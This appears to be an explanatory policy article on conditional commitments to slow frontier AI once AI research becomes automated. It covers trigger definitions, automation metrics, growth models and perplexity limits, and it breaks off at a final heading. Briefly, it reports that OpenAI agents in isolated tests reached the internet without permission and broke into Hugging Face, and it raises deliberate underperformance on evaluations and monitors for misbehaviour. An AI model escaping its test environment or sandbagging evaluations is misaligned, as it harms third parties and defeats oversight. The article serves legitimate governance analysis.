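# Conditional commitments to slow frontier AI once AI research becomes automated

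## What a conditional slowdown commitment is

A conditional slowdown commitment is a promise by a company or state to slow or stop frontier AI development if a stated condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The current debate centres on the condition of automated AI research, which means AI systems doing most or all of the work that human researchers and engineers used to do in making the next generation of AI.

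In 2026, people inside the AI industry called for a slowdown on terms like these. In July, an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models and stay below them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, according to The Business Times (*OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*).

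Both calls are too unspecific for anyone to keep or break as promises. The think tank Institute for Progress notes in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) that "pacing" could cover many policies, and Pachocki specified neither the first limit nor a start date.

### The seven parts

A complete commitment settles seven things. Here they are for an invented company, Northmoor, which trains frontier models.

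| Part | Question | Northmoor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | Whom does the promise bind? | Northmoor and every firm it controls |
| Trigger | What has to become true? | AI systems can carry out, start to finish, nine in ten research projects of the kind that take Northmoor's staff a month |
| Measurement | What is the evidence? | Every three months the best internal model attempts 40 recent, unpublished projects, with the tools and computing power that staff would have |
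| Determination body | Who decides that the trigger has come true? | Three outside experts, by two votes, within 14 days of each test |
| Duty | What must Northmoor then do? | Train no model more capable than its current best; existing products keep running |
| Release condition | When does the duty end? | Outside testers plant sabotage in the automated research, and Northmoor's monitoring catches 95% of it in two tests running |
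| Penalty | What does backing out cost? | Northmoor loses $2 billion that it deposited with a bank on signing |

Suppose that in March the best model completes 29 of the 40 projects. The trigger is 36, so training continues, and the promise has only required Northmoor to run a round of tests. In June a newer model completes 37. The panel has two weeks to check whether the projects had leaked into the training data and whether the graders were too lenient. Two members vote that the result is valid, and training stops. It restarts in November, after the monitoring has passed its second test. If Northmoor had restarted in August, it would have lost the deposit.

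The trigger is a fact about what AI systems can do, while the measurement, a test score, is only evidence of that fact. Northmoor's model might fail projects that it could finish with better tools, or pass because it had seen near copies in training. The commitment therefore needs a determination body to decide whether to believe the score of 37 before the duty applies. The release condition is just as important, because without one Northmoor has promised either a permanent ban or a pause that it can end whenever it likes.

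Proposals differ in who makes the commitment, what triggers the pause, and what happens next. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early scheme for frontier developers, a company whose model fails a set of safety evaluations pauses certain research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too, and they all resume only once they reach stated safety thresholds. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (MacAskill, 2026), a state makes the commitment. Once technical benchmarks and a panel of experts had established that the threshold had been reached, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention.

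### The if-then form

Conditional commitments of this kind go back to 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. Strict requirements would take effect if AI advanced quickly and would relax if it slowed. They wanted companies to publish "if-then" commitments naming the safety measures they would take if they found certain dangerous capabilities in their systems. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development until adequate protections exist.

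Holden Karnofsky gave the fullest early account of this kind of commitment in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked on the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Under his formula, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to put them there. His example is a model that can guide a malicious amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no special expertise. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success (he suggests more than 10%), the model has crossed the "tripwire". The developer may then offer it only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.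 A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Karnofsky also wants the duty to begin when tests show the tripwire is near, because a test can miss an ability that better prompting or further training would bring out.

Much of the appeal of a conditional commitment is that people who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can sign the same document. Someone who expects it next year gets protections next year, while someone who thinks it will never come expects to pay for little beyond some tests. This is useful because experts' estimates of the timing differ by decades. Signing still brings some early obligations. Northmoor, for example, has $2 billion in a bank and three outsiders looking at its unpublished research. But because the early obligations are light, signing reveals little about what a company will do once it is required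 to slow down. Karnofsky does not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggests that early versions include an escape clause that frees a developer from its promise if a rival outside the scheme comes close to building more capable models.

In Karnofsky's scheme, a developer slows down only if its mitigations aren't ready when the model crosses the tripwire. If they are ready, it loses no time and the commitment has worked as intended. A conditional slowdown commitment requires the slowdown itself, so Northmoor stops training in June even if every safeguard it has promised is working. The distinction can blur, because a release condition usually concerns safeguards, and a company that met the condition in advance might argue that its pause should last only a day. Drafters who want a real slowdown need to rule this out, for instance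 by setting a minimum length.

Unlike a conditional commitment, an immediate pause has no trigger, so nobody has to measure one or rule on whether it has been met. That makes a pause easier to explain and leaves fewer numbers to argue over. But companies must immediately give up something they are already doing because of a danger that many of them think is remote, and safety researchers would spend the pause studying weaker models than the ones they are worried about. A conditional commitment avoids both problems but adds the risk that the trigger comes too late or that nobody acts on it.

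One can support both an immediate slowdown and a conditional one. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members disagree about whether to slow aggressively today, but all favour piloting a moderate slowdown now, partly because waiting for the milestone might mean never acting.

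### Why the condition is automated AI research

A model that can help design a pathogen needs safeguards against that use. Automated AI research is a different sort of condition because it could change how fast every other capability arrives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this worry, and its more than twenty authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

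Automating AI research creates a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do the work of expert AI researchers at about the running cost of today's systems, a developer that employed thousands of researchers will in effect have millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, because it can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day and a model uses about 500,000 on a task of up to eight hours. This workforce would work on better algorithms, training data and code. Developers can use these improvements in the next system almost at once, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first. The next system is then cheaper to run or better at research, which enlarges the workforce again.

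Whether it speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas run out. The quantity that captures this is the returns to research effort, *r*. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the effective research effort. The growth of *A* then follows an equation common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, β measures how fast improvements get harder to find, and *r* is λ divided by β. While humans do the research, *E* grows as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it grows with *A*, because better software amounts to more researchers. If *E* is simply proportional to *A*, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β). If *r* is below 1, that exponent is negative and growth slows as the software improves. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if *r* is above 1, each improvement brings the next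 one sooner.

Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill's analysis of historical data on three subfields of AI research, which gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current doubling time for training efficiency, progress reaches ten times today's pace about 17 months after full automation, and a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take five weeks. The result assumes that *r* stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

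The answer is sensitive to *r*. With β still at 1.01, the same calculation gives around 31 months for *r* = 1.2 and under nine for *r* = 1.9. The value of *r* is also quite uncertain, since two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, one of them down to 0.38. The data come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true *r* lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and counting those would raise *r*. This evidence supports little more than the conclusion that *r* is more likely above 1 than below it.

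Chan and colleagues count four frictions that could hold the loop back:

- **Diminishing returns.** This is what *r* measures. Researchers also duplicate each other's work, and some problems are hard to split among many hands.
- **Compute and data.** Researchers must test their ideas on computers. If the necessary experiments grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they do. The supply of internet text is also growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, though models can now learn from their own checked attempts in mathematics and coding.
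- **Tasks that resist automation.** Theory says that fast enough automation elsewhere could make up for them, but there are no good data on which tasks they are.
- **Processes that take time.** A training run can last three months or more however clever its designers are.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the third friction. Frontier agents were given the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them on the basis of poor data and never really changed course. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were judging a machine. Still, full automation would have to include this kind of research judgement.

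The loop is not yet running on its own. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They rely on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, in which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%, a back-of-the-envelope figure that has been rising.

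The argument for committing now is that a tenfold acceleration would leave too little time for decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine the last century's events happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to reply to Khrushchev. A government that started drafting rules after the acceleration began would be in a similar position. Automation would also leave fewer people who might notice problems. In July 2026, some of the roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had set to work on supposedly isolated tests accessed the internet without permission and broke into another company, Hugging Face.

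Automation and acceleration are separate events. Cunningham and colleagues stress that full automation need not cause an intelligence explosion if ideas run out or some input becomes a bottleneck. In their model, acceleration could also begin while people still do part of the research. A trigger tied to automation could therefore fire with no explosion to follow, or fire after one had started. Its advantage is that a company can observe how much of its own research AI systems do, while Chan and colleagues concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is left to future work.

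## How to define the point at which AI research counts as automated

A company can measure its own research in at least three ways: by how much of the work AI systems do, how fast its models are improving, or which research tasks the best model can finish by itself. Each measure can provide several triggers, and the three don't change at the same rate. Judging by figures that companies published in August and September 2026, the industry had already met some of the definitions below and was far from meeting others.

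### The share of work that AI does

One possible threshold is the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone, which a company reaches when it would rather lose its software engineers than give up AI. The AI Futures Project also describes the milestone as the full automation of software engineering, which is slightly different. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's engineering, but nothing can ship without the 5% that engineers still do. The company has nearly automated its engineering, yet it would rather give up the AI, because losing the engineers would stop all work. The company's preference also can't be tested by experiment, because no company will dismiss its engineers to find out. Someone would have to ask managers what they would choose, and the managers will know which answer triggers a slowdown, which could bias their response.

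In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index in an attempt to count work that AI has actually done. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI had listed over sixty tasks, in six categories, that make up research at a frontier company, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At AL0 (automation level 0) AI plays no part. At AL3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it works with no human in the loop.

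Anthropic reviewed Slack messages and other internal records and rated 26% of its AI research at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, and none was at AL5. Whether AI did most of Anthropic's research that month therefore depends on whether "doing" research means collaborating on it or leading it.

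AL4 is the more natural reading, but it depends on a judgement of how closely a person supervises, and a company that wanted to stay below the threshold could add human direction at a few points in each task. The result also depends on whether tasks or hours are counted. If AI leads eight tasks that take two hours each and people lead two that take 40 hours each, AI leads 80% of the tasks but 17% of the hours. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such figures and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

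OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents therefore accounted for 76% of all hours worked, up from less than half before June. But agent hours are a poor measure of automation, because four agents may spend an afternoon on the same bug, and a slower model logs more hours for the same result. OpenAI's breakdown by type of work is more informative, and shows that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

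Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe fourteen indicators that companies could track. Several would serve as a check on a headline share:

- **Researchers' time.** Software could record how researchers divide their day. A shift from writing code to prompting agents and reviewing their output would be strong evidence of automation, though a change in company priorities can also move people's time around.
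- **Spending.** Compute takes a larger part of the research budget as machines replace labour. It also does so when chips get dearer.
- **Use of compute.** Automation should shift computing power towards running models inside the company.
- **Permissions.** A company could list the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. This would be easy to verify on paper, but a company can keep the list short by requiring approvals that nobody thinks about.
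- **Headcount.** Automation should eventually shrink the research staff. Before that, the people who do what AI can't do become more valuable, so a company might keep hiring until quite late.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues advise reading the indicators together and do not set a level at which automation becomes excessive. Anthropic and OpenAI publish metrics on productivity and agent use, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither company has proposed thresholds at which those metrics would trigger limits.

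### Why a large share can mean a small gain in speed

Take a team that spends 30% of its research time on coding, and suppose AI removes 80% of that time. Both shares are assumptions, chosen for illustration. The other 70% of the work takes as long as before, while coding shrinks from 30% to 6%. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 76, so research runs

1 / (0.70 + 0.06) ≈ 1.3

times as fast. AI might be writing nearly every line of this team's code, and the team has still gained only a third in speed. If coding took no time at all, the gain could not exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.4 times.

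Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Anthropic says it has run into this limit because Claude writes most of the company's code and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Review can also directly reduce the gain. If checking the AI's code takes the team above an extra ten days per project, research runs about 1.16 times as fast (1/0.86), which is less than 1.2.

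To double the speed of the work, AI would have to remove 80% of the time from tasks that make up 62.5% of it. On these assumptions, speeding up coding alone would not be enough. AI would also have to take over much of the work of designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results.

Automation also changes the weights. In the 76-day project, coding takes six days, or 8% of the total. Recalculating the automated share from the team's new timesheets would lower it from 30% to 8%, although the AI hasn't changed. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its own researchers' effort. A trigger based on the automated share therefore needs a list of tasks and weights that the parties fix when they sign.

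The calculation assumes that the team does the same work as before, but when code is easier to produce, people try things they would otherwise have skipped. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but adds that its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025.

Research can also speed up while AI's share of the work barely changes. Suppose people run every experiment themselves, half of the experiments turn out to be useless, and a model learns to identify those in advance. The model does a few minutes of work a week, and the team gets through useful experiments twice as fast. AI systems can already do a little of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

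### A doubling in the speed of progress

Since the worry about automated research is mostly about acceleration, a drafter might prefer to measure the acceleration itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, does this in one half of its threshold for AI research. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. Its models might become able to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at a cost within a factor of five. Or it might see a "dramatic acceleration", for which the policy has several tests:

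- Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The doubling holds against two baselines: the rate it would have expected, and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- Automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
- The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

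Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years would increase it 81-fold, and a company that achieved this in one year would have doubled its rate. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because doubling research input doesn't necessarily double progress.

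OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use both ideas in their frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels. A model reaches the lower one if it helps every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024, as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would. It reaches the upper one if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has one level for AI that has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates, and another for AI that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. "Substantially" is vague, and a commitment tied to a fivefold speed-up would take effect far later than one tied to a doubling.

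Outsiders have come closest to testing Anthropic's threshold, a doubling in the pace of research. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. In its 5 November report, METR estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher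 because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released.

One problem with any such number is how it is measured. The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, which consist of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. An independent general index would reduce reliance on companies' own measurements, but it would still be biased towards easily checked tasks. The AI Futures Project suggests one like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private benchmarks so that companies can't train for them.

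The baseline matters just as much. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and it concedes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the proper baseline were 20% faster, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Epoch dates the start of a faster trend in its index to early 2024. A drafter who used 2022 and 2023 as the baseline would count that speed-up towards the trigger, although AI was doing little research at the time.

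Attributing the acceleration to AI is harder still. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it, and attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised progress to 1.72 times the old rate, out of a total of 1.9. At the same 80% share, a trigger that required AI alone to double the rate of progress would be met only when total progress reached 2.25 times the old rate. Anthropic's wording is looser and requires only that a substantial part of the acceleration plausibly come from automation.

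A sustained doubling also takes time to detect. Suppose the pace doubles on 1 January, and the trigger uses the average pace over the past twelve months. That average reaches 1.25 times the baseline at the end of March, 1.5 times at the end of June, and double only at the end of December. A three-month average would rise faster, but one unusually good model could set off the trigger. Anthropic avoids some of this delay by allowing itself to act on a forecast of a doubling.

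Asking the researchers is quicker but much less reliable. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times as fast. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised an internal survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think researchers could err in either direction, since people overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it.

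### Performance on research tasks

Testing what a model can do doesn't require a baseline year or access to a company's Slack. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

AI models are reaching the limits of the tests used to measure them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is at the upper end of what METR can measure without new tasks. A trigger set at a working month, or about 160 hours, would be ten times as long. Models have reached the top of other tests faster. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anyone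 who writes a test into a commitment has to provide for harder versions and say who approves them.

The success rate needs to be chosen as carefully as the task length. A project with ten steps that must all go right succeeds about one time in a thousand if each step succeeds half the time, and about one time in nine if each succeeds 80% of the time. This calculation overstates the difficulty for an agent that notices its failures and tries again, but research often gives no clear signal of failure. Time horizons measured at 80% are also much shorter. Chan, Padarath and colleagues, writing in March, put the best model's 80% horizon at 1 hour and 10 minutes. Part of the gap between that figure and 16 hours is due to newer models, and part is due to the stricter standard.

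A definition based on tests must also specify which tasks to include. Most tests of AI research ability cover software engineering, and few cover choosing what to work on. Real projects also have vaguer goals, last longer and involve more coordination than test tasks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is. A company could also deliberately train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on research tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

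OpenAI's "automated research intern" is a benchmark closer to real work. The company defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. Part of its evidence comes from real requests by its researchers. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July.

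Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows this because an intern works under direction, but it means the milestone measures assistance rather than automation. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include much of the open-ended work that a trigger for automation would need to cover. A stricter definition would cap the number of interventions and have people grade a sample of the uncertain tasks.

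A company could test more directly whether people still contribute by giving the same research tasks to AI systems alone, to people alone, and to people working with AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include this comparison among their indicators. If the AI-only teams do as well as the mixed ones across a wide range of tasks, people no longer add anything, and it would be hard to deny that AI has automated those tasks. But skilled participants are expensive, and the results depend on how good they are, so results from different years are hard to compare if the participants change.

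### Which triggers would have fired

The table applies these definitions to information that was public by the end of September 2026. The two round-number time horizons are illustrations, and Northmoor is the invented company introduced earlier.

| Trigger | Public evidence | Fired? |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies most working hours | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | Yes |
| AI at least collaborates (AL3) on most research | More than 90% at Anthropic | Yes |
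| AI leads (AL4) most research | 26% at Anthropic | No |
| Automated Coder | Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code, but human review was the bottleneck | Probably not |
| Anthropic: full substitution for researchers | No measured area of research at AL5 | No |
| Anthropic: doubled rate of progress | Faster, but not yet twice as fast, in Anthropic's view | No |
| OpenAI (2025 version): fivefold speed for several months | No overall speed figure, and agents still needed steering | No sign of it |
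| Automated research intern | OpenAI announced it on 6 September | Yes, on OpenAI's word |
| 50% time horizon of 16 hours | At least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Yes |
| 50% time horizon of one working month | Beyond the range of METR's tasks | Nobody can tell |
| Northmoor: nine in ten month-long projects | Agents given six days failed on both of two research papers | Almost certainly not |

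The triggers that had been met mostly describe AI as a capable assistant that does a lot of work, while those that hadn't describe AI replacing researchers or changing the pace of the whole field. A promise to slow down "once AI does most AI research" could refer to either kind, so a company in September 2026 could have used real figures to argue that the condition had been met or that it hadn't.

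Since METR's November report, reasonable people could disagree about whether the doubling condition has been met. The estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but the interval extends well past 2, and Anthropic's wording also covers a doubling that the company only expects. METR found no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding. However, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress of the past, and METR's baseline may have been a slow period. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR by promising a report within weeks on where the company stands against its own policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

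### Setting the trigger too early or too late

If the trigger has already been met, a conditional commitment becomes an immediate pause. Anyone who proposed the AL3 definition in September 2026 would have been asking Anthropic to stop at once, and would have lost the signatories who agreed only because they thought the trigger was far off. An early trigger also causes the slowdown at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most useful late in the acceleration, when the risk of going too fast is higher and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. And if a company slows down at great expense and nothing happens, it will be harder to persuade the next time.

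The harm from a late trigger depends on whether the feedback loop makes progress accelerate. In the growth model that Chan, Winter and colleagues use, with average values for their three subfields (*r* of about 1.4), software becomes 2.6 times as good in the first six months after full automation. In the next six months it improves almost fivefold, and by then progress is 2.7 times as fast as it was originally. A second six months of delay therefore does much more harm than the first. If *r* is below 1, progress slows by itself and a late trigger does far less harm.

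Nobody knows which of these cases applies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult either to detect or to rule out in advance, and that existing evidence is not enough to forecast the course of automation. Given this uncertainty and how steeply the harm from acting late can rise, erring on the early side makes sense for a duty that a company can reverse cheaply, but less sense for a long and costly halt.

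The exact threshold may matter less than it seems to. Claude's AL4 share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An S-shaped curve through 1% and 26% on those dates would reach 50% in October 2026 and 90% in February 2027. Two readings can't establish a curve, and the last tasks may well take longer to automate than this one implies. But if the curve is roughly right, negotiators choosing between 50% and 90% would be choosing between dates about four months apart, roughly the length of one large training run.

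Combining measures can do more. Suppose a commitment uses one measure from each family, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing real automation, with errors independent across measures. These figures are invented.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure is enough | 27% | 3% |
| Any two of the three | 3% | 22% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 66% |

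In practice, the benefit would be smaller because the errors would overlap. All three families of measures rely on tasks that are easy to check and on records that the company keeps. Even so, the choice of rule can matter more than the exact number in any one measure. Anthropic's threshold is an any-one rule with two alternatives, either of which is enough to meet it.

A drafter can also use the rules in sequence. Meeting any one measure could bring in frequent testing and outside evaluators, and meeting two could start the slowdown. Anthropic allows for something similar in its policy, writing that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

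## A proposed limit based on how well models predict text

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed a limit that developers could agree on without first agreeing on how much of their research AI does. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. Developers would promise not to build models that score below an agreed number until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. Developers would then agree on further limits.

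### What log-perplexity measures

As a language model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms of these are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −0.92, which add up to −3.22. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.80. Perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, so the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

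Developers already track log-perplexity. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns by lowering its log-perplexity on an enormous body of text. Developers also measure it on held-out text, which is kept out of the training data, to check that the model has learned something general. They can do this during a training run, so a company could stop the run before it crossed a limit.

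### Why Pachocki wants to measure prediction

Pachocki thinks new abilities mostly come from pretraining, and later techniques such as reinforcement learning draw them out. He expects progress in pretraining to stay informative after models outgrow today's benchmarks, as GPT-4 largely outgrew those used for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

He also argues that perplexity could serve as a common benchmark "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process". A log-perplexity of 0.70 is the same whether people or AI systems invented the training method, so nobody would have to determine how much of the research AI had done or how much it had sped up progress. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to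 automation. A limit on perplexity would count all of that improvement, whatever its cause.

Automation is still the reason for Pachocki's urgency. He warns that AI could set off a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. AI has already helped design OpenAI's latest models. He expects it to help with safety research too, but doubts that this help will keep up with the advances in pretraining.

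### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published its scores going back to GPT-3.5. The third column below converts each score into the geometric average probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
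| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The change at 0.76 was abrupt. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and after it upgraded to this model, answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could go through a similar change.

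Pachocki concedes that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Extrapolating from recent progress, he expects more "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them. A limit in that range would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, whereas Karnofsky's tripwires are each tied to a specific danger.

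The link between the score and the abilities may also be weaker than the table suggests. In his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that everything about AI models has been improving over time, so a correlation between falling perplexity and better mathematics doesn't show how much one caused the other. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) also shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer a set of yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 55% every time, so it always favours the right answer, and its log-perplexity is 0.60. The second gives the right answer 95% on nine questions out of ten and 5% on the tenth. It is wrong a tenth of the time, yet its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.35.

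Equal steps in log-perplexity may not be equally important either. Some text is impossible to predict, so no model can go below a certain floor, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where it is. Moving from 0.70 to 0.68 removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 7% if it is 0.40. He expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, which makes it hard to decide where to set a limit there.

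The 0.68 to 0.70 range is a forecast, not Pachocki's proposed first limit. He gives no number or date for that limit and does not say which "other measurements" would count. Reuters noted that he did not specify the milestone, how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

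### Whether developers can compare their scores

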